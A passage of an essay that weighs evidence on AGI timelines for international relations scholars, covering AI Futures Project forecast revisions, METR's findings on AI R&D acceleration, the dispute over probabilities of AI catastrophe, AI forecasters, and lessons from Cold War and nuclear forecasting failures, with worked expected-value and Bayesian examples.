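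Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then moved the two medians back towards earlier dates, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their milestone was an "Automated Coder", an AI system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Their main evidence was the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time (or 80%, in a stricter version). Horizons grow about 3.3 times a year if they double every seven months, and eightfold if they double every four months. A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, put the recent rate at about tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027.

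The modellers' own judgement matters as much as the trend. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. The cut removes about 1.6 doublings, so at a steady four months per doubling, it alone brings the date forward by about six months. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler model from theirs, with eight parameters, which predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

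In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. They added other methods, such as extrapolating from estimates of how much AI already speeds up engineers at AI companies.

Unlike most people who write about AGI, Lifland and Kokotajlo have graded their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, which they later revised to around 75%. At 65%, the scenario's events of 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. AI 2027, the most famous short timeline, had therefore predicted faster progress than occurred, while a tournament of experts and superforecasters had predicted slower progress.

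### What METR found at Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from November 2026. METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and interviewing its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times. They thought most of the acceleration was probably due to AI helping with the research. Their main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

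Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the result surprised METR's own team. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Outsiders can't check most of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

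The staff's own estimates are harder to use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if that is true, it needn't mean that research goes 12 times faster. Suppose that half the time needed to improve a model goes on computer experiments that AI can't hurry. If the other half becomes 12 times faster, the overall speed-up is

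$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.85$$

This is close to what METR measured, though the 50% is invented for illustration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the public version of the August report understated the acceleration in AI development.

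Within five days the AI Futures Project had changed its forecast again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration with its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, and inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74). That put progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would exist before 2029. He and his co-authors now all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They said that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

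OpenAI's figures, published on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026), suggest a much smaller speedup. A Russian summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"), reports that agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate had risen from 13% to 35%. On OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, progress had run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, whereas METR found a 90% speedup at Anthropic. The two companies may really differ, but the comparison is rough because each uses its own version of the index and starting date.

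The writer Ramez Naam thinks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks mislead because their makers need tasks a computer can grade as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He says that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's data were richer than what METR could publish about Anthropic.

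A forecaster with sound probabilities shouldn't be able to predict which way she will revise next, because if she could, she would revise now. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier in April, August and November 2026, which is a mild sign that they were reacting too slowly. But they had moved them later before that, and three revisions in the same direction can happen by chance. The size of the November revision is more worrying, because it depended heavily on one report whose best evidence is secret.

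### Why skill at geopolitics may not transfer

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare the main ways of forecasting AGI: surveys of experts, prediction markets, models based on computing power, extrapolations of measured trends, and scenarios. (Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The researchers found that forecast dates had moved earlier across all the quantitative methods, which they considered a stronger signal because, in their view, the methods are independent. The methods seem less independent than that, because survey respondents, traders and modellers follow the same benchmark results and read one another's forecasts, so a mistake by one group can spread to the rest.

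According to the review, the field has no stock of settled forecasts for checking calibration, benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, and the most influential forecasting models lack independent checks. Forecasts also depend heavily on definitions, and rewording a question about the same definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Agreeing on a definition would not end the disagreement, because people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

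Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for several possible futures and decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Bernstein and his colleagues proposed a similar scenario method for IR in 2000.

A superforecaster's record in politics may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters could learn from hundreds of questions that were resolved within months, but someone who forecasts AGI for 2045 gets no feedback for two decades.

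Superforecasters also start from a base rate, and nobody agrees on one for AGI. An old rule from the mathematician Laplace covers events that have never happened. After *n* years without one, the chance of seeing it within the next *m* years is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

If we count from the 1956 workshop that launched AI research, 70 years have passed without AGI, and the rule gives a chance of 10/81, or about 12%, that it arrives in the next ten. If we count from 2012, when the methods behind today's systems took off, 14 years have passed and the chance is 10/25, or 40%. Both starting points are defensible, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

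It is also unclear who would judge whether the AI Futures Project's milestones had been met. They depend on whether a company would rather lose its researchers or its AI, a choice no company is likely to face in that form, whereas a tournament question about a signed document has a public answer.

### Are probabilities of AI catastrophe any use to governments?

The best-known case against using such numbers in policy is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor republished in 2026. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

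Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. The first is to point to past cases, as a car insurer does. But human extinction through AI resembles no past case, and comparisons such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution don't help us judge whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The second is to derive the probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers can to some extent for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves only the third, which is to report her own judgement, and they think that putting a number on it makes a guess look like a measurement.

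Tetlock would dispute part of this. He has argued that even events like Greece's possible exit from the euro or the collapse of the Soviet Union belong to some wider class of events that a forecaster can count. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such events are far less unusual than extinction by AI.

Their other argument is that a government can't legitimately restrict what people may do without giving them reasons they could accept, and that "forecasters say 10%" isn't such a reason. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would impose real burdens on particular companies and users to guard against a speculative danger.

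The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement about the probability. Suppose a rule would prevent a catastrophe 200 times as costly as the rule itself. It is worth adopting if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 200, or 0.5%. A minister who rejects it on grounds of cost is acting as if the chance were lower than that, but nobody can challenge a figure she hasn't stated. Charles Miller's point that doing nothing in foreign policy also has consequences applies equally to AI.

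The reply is correct but incomplete. The tournament's median estimates for extinction, 3% from the experts and 0.38% from the superforecasters, fall on opposite sides of this minister's threshold, and the institute couldn't use accuracy on the settled questions to choose between them. So giving a number lets others see the minister's judgement but doesn't make it better informed. She could reasonably use the range to find policies that make sense at both ends, such as paying for independent tests of AI systems, and be much more careful about a policy that makes sense only at 3%. The RAND reviewers' advice to prepare for "plausible" scenarios has the same problem, because someone still has to decide which scenarios are plausible.

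### AI systems as forecasters

Some of the newest forecasters are AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes ordinary language models run inside a program that guides their research. The author asked one of them for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, and it gave 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Nobody will know until 2040 whether any of them was right, and three forecasters who read the same sources could easily agree and all be wrong.

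Scored results are better evidence. On the website Metaculus, where people and AI systems compete on the same questions, the best unaided models were approaching the accuracy of the users' combined forecast by May 2026. One estimate was that a model with a good research program would score about 31 by July, against 36 for the best professionals, and that the two would draw level about six months later. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest of about 50 questions, people came first and second and an AI system came third. Halfway through the summer contest, only two of the people and two of the AI systems from the spring's top ten were still doing as well, so luck evidently plays a large part.

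Some developers claim much more. One says that his system turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Nobody has audited his claim, and people whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it.

Even a system that wins these contests will have shown only that it can forecast a few months ahead. Human superforecasters had already shown they could do that before they underestimated AI. But the system can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so researchers could soon learn how its accuracy declines on questions one, two or five years ahead.

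IR scholars have made little use of this evidence. Rendall and his colleagues rely on a survey of researchers' opinions, and Lindsay bases his estimate of approximately zero on his view of AI and of the people who promote it. No known article in an IR journal cites the tournament's results on AI or the scores of AI forecasters. Fearon's complaint about the lack of test data still holds for a nuclear first strike, but test data now exist for elections, ceasefires and border clashes. IR scholars could enter the same contests as the machines and compare scores.

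## Does the surprise of 1989 count for or against taking AI timelines seriously?

The surprise of 1989 supports two opposite lessons about AI. The cautious lesson is that AI timelines deserve little weight:

1. Specialists in world politics did not foresee the end of the Cold War, although it was their own subject and they had studied it for four decades.
2. AGI would be a bigger change, and there are no past cases to learn from.
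3. If experts fail at one forecast, we should put little trust in forecasts of something harder.

The bold lesson is that IR scholars should take the timelines much more seriously than they do:

1. Before 1989 most specialists expected the Soviet system to continue, and some of them ruled out what happened.
2. Scholars who dismiss AGI also expect the future to look like the present.
3. A field that was badly wrong in this way should not rely on the same expectation again.

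Past surprises can be taken as evidence that forecasting doesn't work, or that forecasters expect too little change. Charles Miller says that most analysts missed the fall of the Soviet Union, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the financial crisis of 2008 and the Arab Spring, and that this makes it tempting to give up on forecasting. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig 2011) points out that American defence planners in 1990 expected neither China's rapid rise nor the end of Japan's long boom. Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, concludes that long-range predictions usually fail. But someone could equally conclude that the planners were too quick to assume the world would stay as it was.

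### What distrust of forecasts implies

The cautious lesson depends on AI forecasting being a harder version of what the Sovietologists did, which is only partly true. Most AI forecasters are not the people who misjudged Gorbachev, and they have things to measure. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and predictions of a specific year as weak ones. Nobody in 1988 had a comparable measure of how close Moscow was to letting Eastern Europe go.

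Past AI forecasts are a better reason to doubt AI timelines than the failure to predict the end of the Cold War. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which the experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier failed predictions.

Even if we accept the cautious lesson, it gives us no reason to expect that AGI is far away. "No AGI by 2041" is also a forecast, and in the 1980s the forecasts that failed worst were confident predictions of continuity. Distrust of forecasts should make us less certain, which can raise the probability of an early date. Suppose a scholar accepts 2047 as the middle estimate and assumes the error follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of about five years, AGI has less than a 0.1% chance of arriving by 2031. If she trusts the estimate less and allows 15 years, that chance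 rises to about 14%, and the chance that AGI arrives in 2063 or later rises by the same amount.

She could also move the middle estimate later if she had a separate reason, such as evidence that forecasters with money in AI choose early dates. She can't infer from a poor record alone whether the next forecast will be too early or too late. According to Yusuf's history of nuclear forecasts, *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), American intelligence in 1948 thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb. A report repeated that date in August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

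### Upheavals that never came

The bold lesson is weak in a different way, because it starts from an upheaval that happened. Danzig complains that people count successful predictions and forget to ask how many failed. Winston Churchill is famous for his warnings about Germany, but he also expected too much of the Gallipoli landings in 1915 and underestimated Gandhi. Similarly, we remember the scholars who dismissed the idea that the Cold War would end but forget those who rightly dismissed other possibilities.

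Many forecasts about nuclear weapons have overestimated the threat. In 1957 a US intelligence estimate forecast up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but there were four. Yusuf finds that over six decades most forecasts of how far and how fast nuclear weapons would spread were too pessimistic, and that independent experts made larger errors than the intelligence agencies. He thinks the early forecasters focused too much on which countries could build a bomb and too little on which ones wanted to.

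The best-known forecast of this kind is President Kennedy's. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard 2012) quotes him as saying in March 1963 that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 only six countries had tested a nuclear device, although Israel probably had untested weapons. There are nine nuclear powers today.

Kennedy's forecast was conditional, so it isn't fair to call it simply a failure. Gard's quotation replaces the condition with an ellipsis, but RealClearWorld's *Nuclear Proliferation Is Slow but Frightening* (2021) prints the missing words, "unless we are successful", which referred to negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. The superpowers and Britain agreed on a partial ban that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. A warning like Kennedy's can help to prevent what it describes. According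 to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, credits diplomacy and deal-making for part of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. But he also says that Sweden and Switzerland gave up their programmes because of the cost, which suggests that Kennedy's numbers would have been too high even without the treaties.

The errors are clearer in forecasts outside nuclear policy. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines killed millions in that decade, far fewer than he had predicted. *The Coming War with Japan*, by George Friedman and Meredith LeBard, predicted in 1991 that Japan and the United States would fight a second war, but the two countries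 are still allies.

Suppose that scholars dismiss 100 predicted upheavals and five of them happen. (These numbers are invented, because nobody has a full list of such predictions.) The scholars will be right 95 times, but people will remember the five misses. The misses show that a scholar who gave each upheaval no chance was overconfident and that one who gave each a 5% chance was not, but they don't show that scholars should have expected all 100. A low probability, like the 2% a year that the analyst gave Soviet collapse, sounds like a flat denial until the event happens.

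The history of nuclear forecasts offers some support for taking an event seriously while distrusting its date. Yusuf reports that every country that built nuclear weapons had been on the forecasters' lists of suspects, but that the forecasters misjudged when. The lists also named many countries that never built a bomb, so being on one was weak evidence that a country would. Danzig argues more generally that it is harder to predict when something will happen than what will happen. He cites the historian Niall Ferguson, who found that bond prices did not fall much in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, even though people had discussed a European war for decades.

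### When a 5% chance is worth preparing for

An unlikely event can be worth preparing for, depending on what preparation costs and how much harm it prevents. As an example with invented figures, suppose a foreign ministry thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in the next ten years and can choose between two ways of preparing.

| | Small programme | Crash programme |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 million | $60 million |
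| Loss it prevents if AGI arrives | $300 million | $400 million |
| Probability at which it breaks even | 3.3% | 15% |
| Expected gain at 5% | $5 million | −$40 million |

The break-even probability is the cost divided by the loss prevented:

$$p^* = \frac{10}{300} \approx 3.3\%, \qquad p^* = \frac{60}{400} = 15\%$$

If the ministry thinks AGI is 5% likely, it should pay for the small programme but not the crash one. At 2%, it should pay for neither. The crash programme costs $50 million more than the small one and would prevent only $100 million more in losses if AGI arrives, so the ministry should choose it only if it thinks AGI is at least 50% likely.

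The answer is just as sensitive to how well preparation works. If the small programme prevented half as much harm, its break-even probability would double to 6.7%, and the ministry should drop it even though the forecast hadn't changed. If instead the programme paid for technical staff who would be worth $8 million to the ministry even without AGI, only $2 million of the cost would depend on the forecast, and the break-even probability would fall to about 0.7%.

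Sarma and colleagues build their advice on that last case. They recommend that governments first pay for things that are useful whether AGI comes in 2030, in 2050 or by some unexpected route, such as people who can test AI systems. They also give the case against preparing too much. Money spent on an unlikely danger is not available for present problems, and badly designed rules can stop research whose lost benefits nobody can measure. Officials can also justify almost any spending if they assume the possible catastrophe is large enough.

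The ministry can't ignore dates altogether, because preparations become obsolete. If the risk is constant, a 5% chance over ten years is about a 1% chance over two. If the small programme is obsolete after two years, its expected benefit is about $3 million, which is less than its $10 million cost. The ministry would do better to wait for evidence that AGI is closer, if it could then prepare in time.

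Danzig's advice for the Pentagon fits this situation. He wants it to delay choices that depend on an unknown future and to become much faster at carrying them out. He describes a US military research programme that could produce a million doses of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks. The researchers didn't have to predict which virus would appear, but they still had to think new viruses were likely enough to be worth the money.

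### Scenarios

Planners who don't trust predicted dates often write scenarios instead. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) traces the appeal of scenarios to the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who said they give people "ersatz experience" of unprecedented situations. The oil company Shell developed the method for business, and Singapore's government uses it.

IR scholars have used scenarios mostly for teaching and finding research questions. The New Era Foreign Policy Conference, an annual workshop for doctoral students, asks them to imagine surprising but plausible worlds and work out what research would help policymakers in each, according to Oxford University Press (2016). In *Scenario analysis and political science*, Barma insists that scenarios are not forecasts. One exercise in Geneva included a financial crisis that later happened. She thinks the exercise showed how narrowly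 people usually think about the future, and says its value did not come from being right.

Sus and Hadeed, who worked on a European foresight project, think IR scholars are still hesitant to use scenarios. Their project brought 21 scholars, officials and other experts from 12 countries to Berlin in October 2018 for a two-day workshop using a method called Multiple Scenario Generation. In the usual version, participants list the forces that could shape the future, take them two at a time, and describe the four worlds that result when each force goes one way or the other. If one force is the speed of AI progress and the other is cooperation between the United States and China, one of the four worlds has fast progress and no cooperation, and participants can describe it without saying when it would begin.

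Five forces make ten pairs and, with four worlds for each pair, forty worlds, far more than a ministry can plan for. Someone has to choose a few, and analysts at RAND, whom Danzig quotes, call any small selection "ultimately arbitrary". They tried to avoid this with software that generates thousands or even millions of scenarios and looks for policies that do tolerably well in most of them. But a policy that does badly in 5% of the scenarios is fine only if those scenarios are unlikely, and we can't learn how likely they are by counting them.

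Scenarios can also distort the judgement of the people who write them. Tetlock asked some of the experts in his first study to imagine in detail how various outcomes might come about. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to a complete set of outcomes added up to more than 100%, and the foxes, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were affected most. An IR scholar who has spent two days writing about an AI catastrophe may find it more likely simply because she can picture it.

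Even a good warning may have little effect. Axios points out that governments struggled to respond to COVID-19 after twenty years of reports and war games about that kind of pandemic.

### What conditional analysis leaves out

Conditional analysis, such as Weisiger's essay on what AGI would change if somebody built it, can be careful and useful without a timeline. Policymakers can also use it to see which assumptions matter most. Rendall and colleagues argue that the possibility of people losing control of AGI changes what the United States should do now. They want it to work on AI safety, alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race with China.

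But a conditional argument doesn't show how urgent its subject is. Suppose a research institute can fund only one study, on AGI or on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. If it thinks the blockade is ten times as likely and AGI would do five times as much harm, it should study the blockade, unless one study would be much more useful. If AGI would do fifty times as much harm, it should study AGI. A director who refuses to give numbers will still imply some by her choice, as in the dispute over probabilities of AI catastrophe.

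Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to make their questions more conditional. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether she could change it. She would learn more from two forecasts, one assuming governments restrict the sale of advanced chips and one assuming they don't. Kennedy's warning gave only one of the two forecasts, what he expected if the talks failed.

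### Early indicators

A scholar who won't commit to a date can say in advance what evidence would change her mind. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching, among other things, how well AI systems handle problems unlike their training data, how much AI research the systems do themselves, and whether productivity rises across the economy. They think governments should respond to different signs in different areas. Security officials should act when a system demonstrates a dangerous ability, while policies for displaced workers can mostly wait for changes in jobs and wages, as long as governments have already set up ways to help them.

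Indicators of AI progress can move quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2020 OpenAI's newly released GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the human experts' score of about 90%.

How far such a result should move someone depends on how much more likely it is if AGI is near. Suppose the ministry starts at 5% and sees a result that is four times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, its estimate should rise to

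$$\frac{0.05 \times 4}{0.05 \times 4 + 0.95} \approx 17\%$$

A 5% chance that AGI is near is well above the break-even point for the small programme but far below the 50% at which the ministry should switch to the crash programme. A single piece of evidence would raise the probability from 5% to 50% only if it were 19 times as likely when AGI is near as when it is not. An exam score is probably weaker evidence than that, because a system could answer exam questions and still be unable to do most office work. The ministry should set this ratio for a test before it sees the result, because officials who dislike the result will otherwise find reasons to call the evidence weak.

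Sarma and colleagues advise against turning indicators into trip wires that set off a response automatically. They note that AI systems have passed professional exams and outgrown tests designed to last for years, without any single result changing policy much. Officials can't fully specify the right response in advance, because it depends on circumstances at the time. That is a sensible objection to automatic rules, but without such rules, officials can explain away every result.

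Noticing an indicator does not guarantee a quick response either. In Iraq, roadside bombs caused between 50% and 80% of American deaths from mid-2005 to early 2008, according to a study that Danzig quotes. All the main types of bomb had appeared by 2004 or 2005, but it was late 2007 before the Pentagon acted on requests for vehicles built to withstand them.
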